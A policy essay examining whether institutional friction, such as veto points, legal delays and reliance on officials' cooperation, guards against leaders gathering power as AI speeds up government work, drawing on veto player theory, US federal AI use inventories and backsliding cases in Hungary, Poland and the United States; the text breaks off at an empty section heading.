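# Institutional friction as a safeguard when AI accelerates government decision making

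## What institutional friction is and how AI speeds up government

Institutional friction is anything in the rules or workings of government that makes a decision slower, costlier or dependent on someone else's agreement. For example, a bill may need the votes of two chambers, or a minister may have to wait eight months for a department to write a regulation. Constitutions impose some of this friction deliberately, and some of it is just the time people take to read, write and check things.

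Artificial intelligence (AI) now does part of that reading, writing and checking. Most of this work belongs to the *executive*, meaning the president or prime minister and the ministries, agencies and forces that carry out decisions. Legislatures and courts have fewer staff and fewer tasks to hand over, so the executive could speed up the most. Scholars and officials disagree about whether this is dangerous. Some think the old slowness helped stop a leader or small group from gathering power, while others think slowness mainly gives an advantage to rivals who face fewer limits.

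### The forms friction takes

The most familiar form of institutional friction is the veto. A *veto point* is a stage at which someone can stop a decision, such as a second chamber or a court. A *veto player* is a person or body that must agree before a policy can change. The two overlap but differ. For example, a second chamber controlled by the president's own party is still a veto point, though it may not add anyone who disagrees with the president.

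Political scientists use four terms to describe what vetoes do. Suppose a tax rate is 20 percent, one chamber wants 25, the other wants 30, and each prefers rates closer to its own ideal. The *status quo* is the policy that stays in force if the chambers don't agree, here 20 percent. The *winset* is the set of policies both chambers prefer to the status quo, here any rate between 20 and 30. The *core* is the set of policies that, once in force, the veto players cannot agree to change. Here it runs from 25 to 30, because any change from a rate in that range leaves at least one chamber worse off. *Policy stability* is the difficulty of moving policy far from the status quo.

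Required delay slows a decision without anyone having to refuse it. A *legal delay* is a waiting period fixed by law, such as the weeks in which the public may comment on a proposed regulation. Faster work does not shorten it, so a sixty-day comment period lasts sixty days even if the agency wrote the draft in an afternoon. An *incidental delay* is the time people need to do the work. AI can shorten this delay, and opponents who had come to rely on it then lose that time without any change in the law.

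Authority may also be divided so that no single body can do the whole job. Sunstein (2025), in *The Separation of Powers Is a They, Not an It*, breaks the separation of powers into six distinct prohibitions, one of which is that the legislature may not exercise executive power. In his example from criminal law, Congress can make an act a crime, but the executive decides separately whether to prosecute anyone for it, so a citizen faces punishment only if both agree. The statute has no effect on anyone until the executive acts, even though nobody has vetoed it.

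Another form of friction is the need for many people's cooperation. An order changes nothing until clerks, inspectors or soldiers carry it out, and although the law rarely gives them a veto, they can object, resign or work slowly. Constitutions barely mention this form of friction. It may also be the form most vulnerable to *AI agents*, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction, because they can replace some of the people whose cooperation a leader used to need.

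### The argument for friction, old and new

James Madison made the classic case for friction in newspaper essays supporting the US Constitution, which he had helped write. In *The Federalist 51* (1788), he argued that written rules alone would not keep the branches of government separate. The people in each branch also needed the legal means and a personal motive to resist encroachment by the others: "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." He expected the division between state and national governments to add further protection. *The Federalist 62* (1788) applies this reasoning to the Senate. With a second chamber, a scheme to usurp power would need the agreement of two bodies instead of one, and Madison thought the protection was stronger the less the two resembled each other. In *The Federalist 63* (1788), he also defended the Senate as a body that could delay a measure the public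 demanded in a moment of passion until people had time to reconsider.

Madison conceded that the Senate's check on legislation might in some instances be "injurious as well as beneficial". He also feared the legislature more than the executive. He wrote that the legislature necessarily predominates in a republic, so he wanted to divide it and strengthen the executive. His essays therefore support giving rival bodies the means and motive to resist each other more than they support slowing down a president in particular.

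In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the president's dismissal of a postmaster without the Senate's consent. Justice Louis Brandeis argued in dissent that the framers had adopted the separation of powers "not to promote efficiency but to preclude the exercise of arbitrary power", and that the "inevitable friction" among three departments was meant to save the people from autocracy. His dissent never became law. But the case is more relevant to AI than his broad language suggests, because it concerned an ordinary official's job. A postmaster can more safely refuse the president if the president cannot dismiss him alone.

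In *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance*, University of Virginia law professor Michael Livermore (2025) argues that liberal democracies "operate on friction" and that even an elected leader should meet resistance from agency officials who talk back and slow-walk decisions they oppose. He uses "algocracy" for systems in which algorithms support an administration of people who can still argue with one another, and "algoarchy" for systems in which those people are gone and authority flows without obstruction. He does not think keeping a human in the loop is enough, because isolated workers who click "approve" all day have only formal control. He does accept that algorithms suit some tasks. The essay gives no historical case in which resisting officials stopped a seizure of power, so its argument about institutional design still needs to be tested against the historical record.

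Friction is also a theme of the security technologist Bruce Schneier's work on AI and democracy, but he allows more exceptions than Livermore. Gao's *Friction Is a Feature, an Interview with Bruce Schneier* calls friction a pillar of democracy but adds that some of it harms democracy. Language barriers, for instance, shut citizens out of public services, so translation software that lowers them is a gain. *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) describes a harder case, in which the US health department hired the data company Palantir to scan grant applications and flag those out of line with the administration's policy. Sanders and Schneier see the problem as the policy itself more than the idea that agencies should comply with executive orders. Livermore's reasoning leads to the opposite view, because the officials who would once have argued over individual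 applications were part of the protection. The two accounts therefore disagree on whether obstructing a lawful order counts as a safeguard.

Sunstein adds a caution that applies to all of these writers' arguments. If the executive is lazy, corrupt or beholden to private groups, laws on clean air or workplace safety go unenforced because enforcement requires its agreement, and friction protects whoever benefits from inaction.

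### What AI already does for governments

The United States has the most detailed public record of government AI use. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, combines the agencies' annual lists of AI uses in its *2025 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory*, under an executive order and an act of Congress. The complete version, last updated on April 14, 2026, has 3,611 entries, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026).

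Government Executive put the growth at 105 percent, starting from a count of 1,757 uses in 2024, but CDO Magazine's *Federal Agencies Report 3600+ AI Use Cases as Adoption Accelerates* (2026) gives the 2024 total as 2,133, which fits the 69 percent rise in Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). Even the 69 percent figure overstates the change. NASA went from 18 uses to 425 largely because it began to report research projects it had previously left out, according to a spokeswoman in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* (2026). Without NASA in either year, growth is about 51 percent.

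Many of the entries in the federal AI inventory are plans. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) counts 1,818 uses that agencies had deployed or were piloting. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* counts another 1,479 still in development and 314 retired. Brookings found that nearly 60 percent of the entries that gave a stage were at the pilot stage or earlier, which suggests that somewhat more than a thousand uses are in regular operation. The inventory leaves out the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, which have some of the most consequential uses. Brookings mentions Wall Street Journal reports that the military used Anthropic's Claude in the operation that captured Nicolás Maduro, the former president of Venezuela.

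None of these figures measures speed. A count of uses doesn't show how many weeks any of them saved, and Sanders and Schneier note that the typical entry is a single sentence. AI has got much further with some parts of government work than with others, so it helps to consider drafting, analysis, enforcement and execution separately.

AI has already made drafting faster in government. Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, said more than three quarters of the largest U.S. agencies gave at least 10,000 employees access to a major chatbot in 2025, FedScoop reported. Employees use the tools to write memos, summaries and translations, and some agencies use them to draft regulations. Canada's federal government has built its own translation system, GCtranslate, to help its civil service work in English and French.

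AI can also do much analysis quickly, at least when the work is checking many documents against a standard. The office that runs the US health department's programs for children and families has tools to pick out grants and job descriptions that conflict with the president's orders against diversity programs. Ueland suggested going further and using AI to check that agencies carry out policy in line with "presidential intent". For work that needs more expert judgment, the evidence is still mostly forecasts. For example, the acting commissioner for patents predicts that agents could shorten patent review to one year (Graham, 2026, *USPTO looks to AI agents to ease examiner workloads*).

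In law enforcement, AI speeds up finding people, but an arrest still takes officers and a criminal conviction still takes a court. The inventory has 285 law enforcement uses by AI Analytics' count, and Brookings found that they make up 54 percent of the Justice Department's entries and 36 percent of Homeland Security's. Gao mentions facial recognition and email analysis at the immigration enforcement agency. China has gone furthest in automating this work. Gao cites reports of a surveillance network there with seven hundred million cameras and of systems that evaluate citizens' behavior.

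Execution, where software carries out the decision, lags behind. The US Energy Department is testing AI to control nuclear reactors, although automated reactor control is not new and the project began under the previous administration. Albania has announced that an AI avatar will choose all its government's suppliers, under contracts worth more than a billion dollars a year. Livermore thinks this may be defensible in a country with a known corruption problem, but warns that officials' freedom to award contracts can help local groups build alliances that challenge the governing coalition.

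Staffing cuts and the way agencies classify their tools could both close the gap quickly. After cuts to the workforce, an Agriculture Department IT official described keeping a human in the loop as "untenable" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). US rules require testing, monitoring and a way to appeal only for "high-impact" uses, those in which AI is "the principal basis" for a decision, and agencies put 445 uses, or 12 percent, in that class. In August 2026 the government's personnel agency advised that AI used to help evaluate job applicants probably falls outside it (FedScoop, 2026, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*). A tool can therefore stay out of the stricter class if an official merely signs off on its recommendations. Brookings found that more than 85 percent of the deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the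 required information on safeguards.

### How elected leaders gather power

Speed matters because of how democracies now tend to decay. *Democratic backsliding* is the decline of an existing democracy's institutions, driven by those in office. *On Democratic Backsliding* (Bermeo, 2016) distinguishes several varieties. In a coup, soldiers or other state elites illegally try to oust the sitting executive. In an executive coup, a freely elected leader suspends the constitution and takes power in one sweep, as Alberto Fujimori did in Peru in 1992. Bermeo counted five executive coups in the 1990s but only one in a democracy between 2000 and 2013, in Niger.

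*Executive aggrandizement*, in which elected executives weaken, one by one, the bodies that limit them, has taken their place. The leader stays in office and uses legal channels, usually with a vote at each step, and so can present every change as the will of the people. Bermeo's leading example is Turkey. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's government passed more than five hundred laws in its first two years. A 2010 referendum gave the president the power to name fourteen of the seventeen Constitutional Court judges. A 2014 law extended the justice minister's control over the body that oversees judges, and within six months more than three thousand judges had lost their posts.

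Turkey did all this without AI. A disciplined majority in parliament was enough to produce new laws quickly, which is reason to doubt that slow drafting was ever much of an obstacle to a leader who controls the votes. Coups and aggrandizement also meet different kinds of friction. Someone staging a coup needs many people to obey an illegal order within hours. A leader engaged in aggrandizement needs majorities, compliant courts, and officials willing to apply a long series of lawful measures, but has years to find them.

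### Three claims to test

People who argue about friction and AI often run three claims together, and the evidence for each is of a different kind.

One claim is that friction limits how much power leaders can gather. Researchers in comparative politics can test this by checking whether leaders who face more veto points, longer delays or more independent officials have gathered less power. The main difficulty for the claim is *unilateral action*, in which the executive decides alone by order, decree or declaration. If leaders can bypass an obstacle this way, it may slow honest governments more than dangerous ones.

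Another claim is that AI removes friction. The evidence so far supports this for incidental delay and gives some reason to expect it for dependence on officials. But delays required by law remain unless someone changes the law, and senators can still vote against a bill even if AI drafted it quickly.

The third claim is that keeping friction gives an advantage to a *less constrained actor*, meaning a rival state, company or branch of government that faces fewer checks than the one being slowed. Most people who make this claim have foreign competitors in mind, but the definition also covers the executive. If a legislature insists on reading everything by hand while the ministries it is supposed to check do not, its caution leaves it further behind them.

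## How veto points hold policy in place

The standard account of how vetoes affect policy comes from the political scientist George Tsebelis. In *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995), he compared countries by whose agreement a policy change needs, rather than by the usual constitutional labels. These veto players may be institutions named in the constitution, such as the American president, House and Senate, or the parties in a governing coalition. Counting them groups countries in unexpected ways. *Veto Players* (2002) puts the United States with Italy, because both have many, and the United Kingdom with Greece, because each has only one.

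### Ideal points, winset and core

A player's *ideal point* is the policy it would choose if it could decide alone. Tsebelis assumes that each player prefers whichever of any two policies is closer to its ideal point.

Suppose the policy is defence spending, on a scale from 0 to 100, and the status quo is 40. A party with an ideal point of 60 prefers anything between 40 and 80 to the status quo, because every value in that range is less than 20 away from 60. If it governs alone, it moves spending to 60. If a party at 50 also has a veto, that party accepts only values between 40 and 60, because it is 10 away from the status quo. The overlap of the two ranges, called the winset, is 40 to 60, half as wide as the range the party at 60 would accept alone.

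Adding a veto player can never widen the winset, since a new player can only rule out policies the others would have accepted. Moving the players apart doesn't widen it either. If the party at 50 moves to 45, further from the party at 60, it accepts only policies from 40 to 50, and the winset halves again. Tsebelis measures policy stability by the size of the winset, because a small winset leaves few ways to change a policy and rules out large changes.

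Some newcomers make no difference. A third party at 55 accepts anything from 40 to 70, which includes everything the parties at 50 and 60 could agree on, so its veto never matters. Tsebelis calls this the absorption rule, and *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis 2000) shows that it also holds when players decide several issues at once. If all the other players are closer to a proposal than to the status quo, a player whose ideal point lies among theirs is closer to it too, and so has no reason to block it.

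In France, for example, government ordinances need the president's signature, which is a formality when the president comes from the parliamentary majority. In the 1980s President François Mitterrand, a Socialist, faced a right-wing majority and refused to sign its ordinances. The majority then passed the measures as ordinary laws, which a French president cannot veto.

If the third party's ideal point is 35 instead of 55, the parties deadlock. That party is 5 away from the status quo of 40, so it accepts only policies from 30 to 40, while the parties at 50 and 60 accept nothing below 40. On a single line, the core runs from the lowest ideal point to the highest, and a status quo inside it cannot move. With parties at 50, 55 and 60, the core covers 50 to 60, so a status quo of 40 can move. Moving the third party to 35 extends the core down to 35, so it includes 40.

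The deadlock depends on where policy starts. If defence spending stood at 10, the party at 35 would accept anything up to 60, and so would the other two, so the same three vetoes would allow a very large change. Vetoes therefore protect a policy that lies among the players' preferred positions much better than one they have all come to dislike. Tsebelis also warns that the theory predicts stability more reliably than change. Many veto players with distant views make large changes very hard, but having only one doesn't guarantee change, since a lone veto player who likes the status quo will not change it.

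The winset is the set of policies that can pass, and whoever makes the proposal chooses among them. With vetoes at 50 and 60, the party at 60 can offer a figure just under 60 and the party at 50 will accept it. If the party at 50 makes the offer, it gets exactly 50. Tsebelis calls the player who makes such a take-it-or-leave-it offer the agenda setter. This is usually the government in parliamentary systems and the legislature in presidential systems, where the legislature writes the bill and the president signs or vetoes it.

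Most real veto players are chambers or parties, and different majorities can form inside them. Tsebelis accounts for this with the *yolk*, a small circle near the centre of the members' ideal points. If the yolk has radius *r* and its centre is a distance *d* from the status quo, the chamber accepts nothing further than *d* + 2*r* from that centre, whereas a single person whose ideal point was at the centre would accept nothing further than *d*. The yolk is larger when members disagree more, so a divided chamber is somewhat easier to move than a united one. Tsebelis uses this to explain what happened to Bill Clinton's health plan. The status quo lay between the president, the House and the Senate, so the ambitious reform failed, but disagreement within each chamber left room for small changes later.

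### Evidence from laws

In *Veto Players and Law Production in Parliamentary Democracies*, Tsebelis (1999) tested the theory on laws and decrees about working time and working conditions in fifteen Western European countries between 1981 and 1991. He drew them from the International Labour Organization's database and an encyclopedia of labour law. Governments whose parties stood further apart produced fewer significant laws. This held after he controlled for how long each government lasted and how far its views were from the previous government's.

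Countries with many veto players passed more laws overall, but most of their labour laws were minor and few were significant. Those with one or a few veto players passed fewer laws but more significant ones. The number of laws a parliament passes is therefore a poor guide to how much it changes policy, which matters when AI makes laws easier to write.

The study covered only 75 significant laws, about five per country over the decade. Angelova, Bäck and colleagues ran a much larger test in *Veto player theory and reform making in Western Europe* (2017). They coded more than 1,000 country reports by the Economist Intelligence Unit, using OECD surveys to fill gaps, and identified about 5,600 reforms of social, labour, economic and tax policy in thirteen countries over twenty years. They then asked whether governments made fewer reforms per year when their most extreme parties stood further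 apart.

They found no effect across all governments taken together, but they did find one in *minimal winning cabinets*, coalitions that would lose their majority if any party left. In those, the predicted number of reforms fell from about 21 a year to about 14 as the distance between the parties rose from the smallest in the data to the largest. The 1999 study had found the same difference between kinds of government, though it had few cases of the other kinds.

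If a coalition has more parties than it needs for a majority, the others can outvote one of them. If a government has no majority, it needs votes from opposition parties, whose vetoes do not appear in a list of cabinet members. A party's veto seems to hold policy in place when the others cannot act without its agreement, and formal membership of the government isn't enough. But the larger dataset counts every measure in a package separately and does not weight reforms by size, so a bundle of small adjustments scores higher than one sweeping change. The main analysis also left out second chambers and courts.

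Other tests have given mixed results. Becher (2009), in *Constraining Ministerial Power*, found that veto players limited how far ministers could bend labour market policy towards their party's goals in industrial democracies between 1973 and 2000. Angelova and colleagues mention a study of 52 international labour conventions in which veto players did not predict which countries ratified them. In the United States, David Mayhew found that Congress passed as many significant laws when different parties held the branches as when one party held them all, which looks like a clear failure for the theory. Tsebelis answers that the Senate needs 60 of its 100 votes to end debate on a bill, so most important laws require some minority party support even when one party controls every branch. This is plausible, but researchers can explain away many failures if they can revise the list of veto players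 after seeing the results.

Europe's move away from unanimous voting fits the theory well. Until the mid-1980s, the Council of Ministers, then the decisive body in European lawmaking, decided by unanimity, so every member government had a veto. The Single European Act of 1987 introduced decisions by a large majority, and the member states completed the single market within five years through hundreds of new laws. This is only one case, and governments that agreed to give up their vetoes probably already wanted more legislation.

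### Evidence from budgets and growth

Researchers can rarely place every party in the world on a common scale, so comparisons beyond Western Europe use a simpler measure. *The Institutional Environment for Economic Growth* (Henisz, 2000) builds an index of political constraints for as many as 157 countries. The index runs from 0, where the executive can do as it likes, towards 1, where no policy change is possible.

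The index comes from the same geometry as the defence example. For an executive and one legislative chamber, Henisz places their ideal points and the status quo ¼, ½ and ¾ of the way along a line and considers all six possible orders. In two of them the status quo is in the middle, so nothing can pass and the constraint is 1. In the other four the winset covers half the line, so the constraint is ½. The average is (1 + 1 + ½ + ½ + ½ + ½) / 6, or ⅔. If the executive's party fully controls the chamber, the score falls to 0, and Henisz adjusts for cases in between according to how many parties share the seats. An election can therefore remove most of a country's measured constraint without a constitutional change.

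Henisz found that countries with higher scores had faster economic growth. The proposed reason is that investors hold back from roads, power plants and other projects that take decades to pay off if a government can change taxes and regulations at will. In *Political Institutions and Policy Volatility*, Henisz (2004) then tested whether checks and balances make policy more stable, and found that they make government spending and revenue less volatile.

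Antonio Fatás and Ilian Mihov reached similar results with a different method. In *The Case for Restricting Fiscal Policy Discretion* (2003), they studied 91 countries and found that political constraints explain much of the difference in how prudently governments manage their budgets. In *Policy Volatility, Institutions, and Economic Growth* (2013), they estimated how government consumption normally moves with the economy in each of 93 countries, and treated the remaining swings as policy volatility. Countries with more volatile policy grew more slowly. An earlier version, *Policy Volatility, Institutions and Economic Growth*, estimates that one standard deviation more volatility lowers long-term growth by about 0.75 percentage points a year, which would leave an economy about a fifth smaller after thirty years. Besley and Mueller, in *Volatility and Political Institutions*, start from the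 related pattern that growth itself is steadier where constraints on the executive are strong.

Countries with strong constraints also differ from others in wealth, history and other ways. Fatás and Mihov tried to account for these differences with statistical methods meant to separate cause from coincidence. The finding that constraints steady budgets is fairly well supported, but it concerns ordinary spending. Whether vetoes also stop a leader from weakening courts and rivals is a separate question.

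Stability also preserves mistakes. Henisz cites German labour market reform and Brazilian budget reform as cases where checks and balances locked in bad policy. His growth results suggest that checks and balances do more good than harm on average, but he leaves open when a country loses more from inflexibility than it gains from stability. Two studies that Tsebelis cites show the pattern more generally. Robert Franzese found that rich countries with many veto players kept whatever budget habits they had, so Italy continued to run high deficits and Switzerland low ones. Daniel Treisman, comparing 87 countries in the 1970s and 1980s, found that federal systems kept inflation low in developed countries and high in developing ones.

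Tsebelis does not say whether stability is good, because he thinks people who like the status quo will want it and people who dislike it won't. He contrasts established civil rights with apartheid South Africa. He also expects that deadlocked coalitions will tend to fall, and that a presidential system that cannot solve its problems may give way to military rule. Vetoes therefore do not always protect against abuse. If a leader has already taken control of a court, the players who benefit can veto attempts to undo this.

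### What AI changes

The winset, the set of policies that can replace the current one, depends on the players' ideal points and the status quo, not on drafting time. Faster drafting alone therefore does not give a government a new majority. Clinton's health plan, for example, collapsed after two years of work because congressional committees proposed so many contradictory changes. If AI had produced the draft in a week, the plan would still have gone to the same committees.

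Easier drafting does matter for small changes. Tsebelis notes that when changing a policy is itself burdensome, players won't bother with a change that gains them little. If a coalition can only agree to raise defence spending from 40 to 42, the change may not be worth a year of officials' time, but it could be worth an afternoon. AI would therefore tend to increase the number of minor laws. On a single issue, these changes together cannot move policy further than the vetoes allow. If one party wants spending at 50 and the other at 60, it will settle somewhere between the two, however many steps that takes.

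Speed matters more when agreement is temporary. Suppose an election replaces the party at 35 with one at 45. The three veto players can now agree on anything from 40 to 50, but perhaps only until the next election. A government that needs a year to prepare each bill will change policy on only a few subjects in that time, while one with AI could have bills ready on every subject where the new coalition agrees. The vetoes are as strong as before, but they protect fewer policies because the government has time to pass more bills.

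AI could also help players find deals they would otherwise miss. The parties in the example might also bargain over pension spending, where the status quo is again 40. The party that wants defence at 60 wants pensions to stay at 40, the party that wants defence at 50 wants pensions at 50, and the party that wants defence at 35 wants pensions at 70. The table gives each party's squared distance from its ideal combination, so lower numbers are better.

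| Party's ideal (defence, pensions) | Status quo (40, 40) | Raise defence only (45, 40) | Raise pensions only (40, 50) | Raise both (45, 50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 40 | 400 | 225 | 500 | 325 |
| 50, 50 | 200 | 125 | 100 | 25 |
| 35, 70 | 925 | 1,000 | 425 | 500 |

The party that wants more for pensions vetoes the defence increase, and the party that wants more for defence vetoes the pension increase. Yet all three parties prefer a package of both increases to the status quo. Anyone could find this deal by hand with two issues and three parties, but forty issues and six parties produce an enormous number of possible combinations, which computers are good at searching. AI could therefore help parties pass laws that looked impossible when they considered each issue separately, without weakening anyone's veto.

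This conclusion comes from the model, and several things could keep it from holding in practice. Once policy lies inside the triangle formed by the three parties' ideal points, no package on those two issues can please all of them. Parties also have reasons to hide what they would accept, since a party that reveals its limit will probably be offered exactly that. And parties want votes as well as policies, which better search does not change. Angelova and colleagues note that opposition parties may refuse a proposal they prefer to the status quo because the government would take the credit or their own voters would punish them for compromising.

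Promises about the future could make still more deals possible. A party might accept a law it dislikes today in return for being allowed to decide policy on another subject next year. Tsebelis leaves such trades out of his theory because almost any outcome becomes possible once players can make them. Such trades are rare partly because it is hard to keep track of many promises and to trust that others will keep them. AI could help parties keep track of promises, but it could do much less to help them trust each other.

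The gains from better search would also go mostly to the agenda setter, which can pick the acceptable package it likes best. In a parliamentary system that is the government, so a cabinet with good AI tools could get more out of its coalition partners even though each keeps its veto. Partners with similar tools can respond with their own packages.

The danger from multiplying proposals is different and depends on how a parliament is organised. When a single chamber decides several issues by majority and has no stable coalition, different majorities may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Richard McKelvey showed in 1976 that someone who controls the order of votes in such a chamber can, in principle, lead it almost anywhere through a series of proposals that each beat the last. Finding such a series by hand would be very hard, but AI might make it practical. The strategy needs members to vote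 on each proposal without thinking about the next one. McKelvey later showed that if members look ahead, the outcome stays within a limited distance of the chamber's centre, and that distance is small in a large parliament. Disciplined parties and a second chamber with different views make the strategy harder still.

All of this assumes that veto players know what they are agreeing to. Tsebelis reasons that no rational player accepts a policy it likes less than the status quo, but a player can only make that comparison if it knows what a bill would do. If ministries send five times as many bills, a small coalition partner with few staff may approve some that it would have blocked. It can protect itself by refusing anything it hasn't had time to study, though it would lose some bills it would have liked. Refusing by default doesn't work for measures that take effect unless someone objects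 in time.

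## Whether veto points stop leaders from gathering power

Vetoes make budgets steadier and labour laws harder to change. They face a harder test when leaders are gathering power, because these leaders usually attack the courts, chambers and commissions that hold the vetoes. Some political scientists study this by comparing the world's democracies over several decades to find institutions that predict whether a democracy survives. Others study a few countries and ask what each person with a veto did when an elected government tried to weaken the courts.

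### Which institutions help democracies survive

*Safeguarding Democracy* (Graham, Miller and Strøm, 2017) covers every democracy from 1975 to 2015, a period in which 37 democracies broke down. It counts a country as a democracy if it chose its leaders in free and fair elections and most men could vote. This narrow definition leaves out limits on the executive. Many measures of democracy include them, so a study using such a measure would find that limits and democracy go together simply because one is part of the other.

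They described each country's institutions with 19 indicators, most of them based on written constitutional rules. Factor analysis, a statistical method that finds indicators that tend to occur together, sorted the 19 into three groups. Inclusive institutions guarantee particular groups a share of power, for example through reserved offices or a minority veto over language policy. Dispersive institutions divide authority between territories, as federalism does. Constraining institutions limit what anyone in power can do to individuals, minorities and the losers of elections. They include independent courts, non-partisan electoral commissions, civilian control of the armed forces and protection of religious freedom.

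The authors then checked whether a country's institutions in one year predicted whether it was still a democracy five years later. They used a five-year gap because governments in trouble often change their institutions, and a shorter gap could make those last-minute reforms look like causes of the collapse. They also controlled for income, economic growth, dependence on oil and gas, ethnic divisions, earlier breakdowns and how democratic the surrounding region was.

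Only constraining institutions consistently helped democracies survive. A democracy with typical constraints had a 95.1 percent chance of lasting another five years. A score for constraining institutions one standard deviation higher raised this to 97.5 percent, roughly halving the risk of breakdown. If those rates held for twenty years, about 18 percent of democracies with typical constraints would break down, compared with about 10 percent of those with stronger ones. Constraining institutions also helped in all ten tests on groups of countries where democracy is fragile, such as poor countries, new democracies and countries that had recently had a financial crisis.

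Their explanation concerns the losers of elections as much as the winners. A party that trusts the courts to protect its rights and ensure a fair election next time has less reason to back a coup when it loses. South Africa's 1996 constitution, for example, reassured business owners and the white minority that they would keep their property under a government they had not voted for. Courts can also stop winners directly. Judges in several African countries enforced term limits on sitting presidents, and courts in Ukraine overturned a fraudulent election in 2004.

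Federalism had no detectable effect on survival in general but reduced it after civil wars. Among countries that had been through an ethnic war, moving from the 10th to the 90th percentile on the dispersive index lowered the five-year chance of survival from 95.7 percent to 61.9 percent. Madison expected the division between state and national governments to protect liberty, but these results don't support that as a general rule. One possible explanation is that regional leaders in divided countries can use their own budgets, and sometimes their own armed groups, to challenge the national government. It is unclear how much of the harm comes from drawing regions along ethnic lines.

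More surprisingly, when Graham and colleagues added Henisz's index of political constraints, which measures veto points and predicts steadier government budgets, they found that it had no effect on democratic survival. They conclude that survival depends on the particular protections in their constraining index, "and not veto players more generally". The test is demanding because they included Henisz's index alongside other measures, such as civil liberties, that may pick up part of its effect. Still, a legislature's power to block a budget apparently doesn't protect democracy the way an independent court does.

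The evidence is thinner for the danger most relevant here, an elected leader who gathers power. Graham and colleagues sorted breakdowns into military coups, violent uprisings and *self-coups*, in which a civilian leader shuts down or overrides the other branches. Constraining institutions protected against military coups and violent uprisings. The estimate for self-coups pointed the same way but was too weak to distinguish from chance. The data include only 37 breakdowns, about a dozen of each type on average, so the study could easily have missed a real effect.

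Civilian control of the armed forces, one of the constraining institutions, makes a military coup less likely because soldiers obey the elected government. It may also help a leader attempt a self-coup, which requires soldiers who obey.

Inclusive institutions made little difference overall, but they did protect against self-coups. When a constitution reserves offices for several groups, the leader has to govern with some people who owe their positions to someone else.

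Graham and colleagues also counted only complete breakdowns. They mention Hungary, Poland and Turkey separately from the 37, as countries where democracy had eroded. In their data, a democracy therefore survives if its leader packs the courts but keeps holding competitive elections, which is how executive aggrandizement usually works.

In *How democracies prevail* (2021), Vanessa Boese and colleagues separated a democracy's ability to avoid decline from its ability to avoid breakdown once decline has started. They found that democracies were more resilient when courts placed strong constraints on the executive. This supports the case for independent courts, but leaders who want more power usually attack the courts early, so weak courts may be a sign that decline has already begun rather than its cause.

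### When the veto player is on the leader's side

In Tsebelis's theory, a veto makes no difference if its holder wants what the leader wants, and political parties are the most common reason they agree. Kukec, Simon and Stenberg (2025), in *Rule of law backsliding across regime types*, compared six countries whose elected governments tried to weaken the rule of law. The governments of Hungary, Poland and the United States got much further than those of the United Kingdom, Romania and Brazil. Each group contains one parliamentary system, one with both a prime minister and a directly elected president, and one presidential system, so the form of government does not explain the difference. Kukec, Simon and Stenberg think the outcome depended on how united the governing party was.

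Hungary had few vetoes to begin with. Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won enough seats in 2010 to change the constitution alone, helped by a rule that gave extra seats to the largest party. The president could send bills back, but parliament elected the president. Fidesz enlarged the Constitutional Court and appointed four new judges close to the party. It lowered the retirement age for judges across the court system, which forced many out and let the government choose their replacements. It also created a parliamentary committee, which it controlled, with the power to rewrite other committees' decisions.

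Poland is a better test because its president had a strong veto. Law and Justice (PiS), which took power in 2015, had a majority in parliament but not the three fifths it needed to override a veto, so President Andrzej Duda could have stopped its changes to the courts. He had belonged to PiS until his election that year, and he signed most of the bills, often unusually quickly. But in July 2017 he vetoed a plan to replace all the Supreme Court's judges and put the council that selects judges under political control. Parliament passed slightly amended versions a few months later, and he signed them.

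PiS also made its opponents' work slower. It required a two-thirds majority on the Constitutional Tribunal to strike down a law. It introduced some of its own bills in the names of individual members of parliament, because those went through a simpler procedure. A government that controls the rules can move friction from itself to the bodies that check it. A count of veto points would have shown little change, since the Tribunal could still annul laws.

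The United States has more formal checks than either country. Kukec and colleagues argue that these checks weakened as the Republican Party became more united, both nationally and around Donald Trump. Republican senators kept more than 100 federal judgeships open for him in his first term, and their leaders prevented his conviction in both impeachment trials. In 2025 Congress did little to defend its powers over tariffs, spending and the creation of agencies, although some Republicans supported a bill to limit the tariffs. "We are all afraid," said Lisa Murkowski, a Republican senator from Alaska, describing the risk of retaliation. Kukec and colleagues regarded the courts as the most promising remaining check because judges were still ruling against the administration.

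In the other three countries, people with vetoes had reasons to use them:

- In the United Kingdom, Boris Johnson suspended Parliament for five weeks in 2019, and the Supreme Court overturned the suspension. Johnson expelled 21 of his own members of parliament for opposing him over leaving the European Union. He later resigned as prime minister after a revolt in his cabinet, and a committee with a Conservative majority found that he had lied to Parliament.
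- In Romania, the governing Social Democrats tried to weaken anti-corruption prosecutions that threatened their own leader. President Klaus Iohannis belonged to a rival party and sent bills to the Constitutional Court, which slowed them. The attempt ended when the junior coalition partner left in a dispute over who would run for president.
- In Brazil, Jair Bolsonaro had joined a small party that won about a tenth of the lower house, and he refused to bargain for a majority. Congress blocked some of his bills and decrees, and state governors resisted him during the pandemic with the Supreme Court's support.

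These vetoes worked, but not because their holders were especially devoted to democracy. Romania's junior coalition partner had supported the attacks on the courts until it lost an argument about a candidate. This fits Madison's idea that ambition should counteract ambition better than it fits the idea that good rules restrain bad leaders.

Kukec and colleagues chose their cases because party unity and the leader's success already seemed to go together, so the comparison can show how unity helps but not how often. They admit that Johnson might have failed even with a united party. Unity may also follow success, since politicians tend to rally behind a winning leader. But the Polish case is hard to explain without party loyalty, because the president had the legal power to stop the bills and used it against a major change to the courts only once.

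The same reasoning may explain why federalism does so little on average. Opposition mayors in Poland's large cities resisted the government because PiS never won most city halls. In Romania, the ruling party also held local government, and many local officials were under investigation for corruption, so they supported the campaign against prosecutors. Regional governments protect against a national leader when rivals run them, which depends more on elections than on the constitution.

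### Leaders who lack a majority

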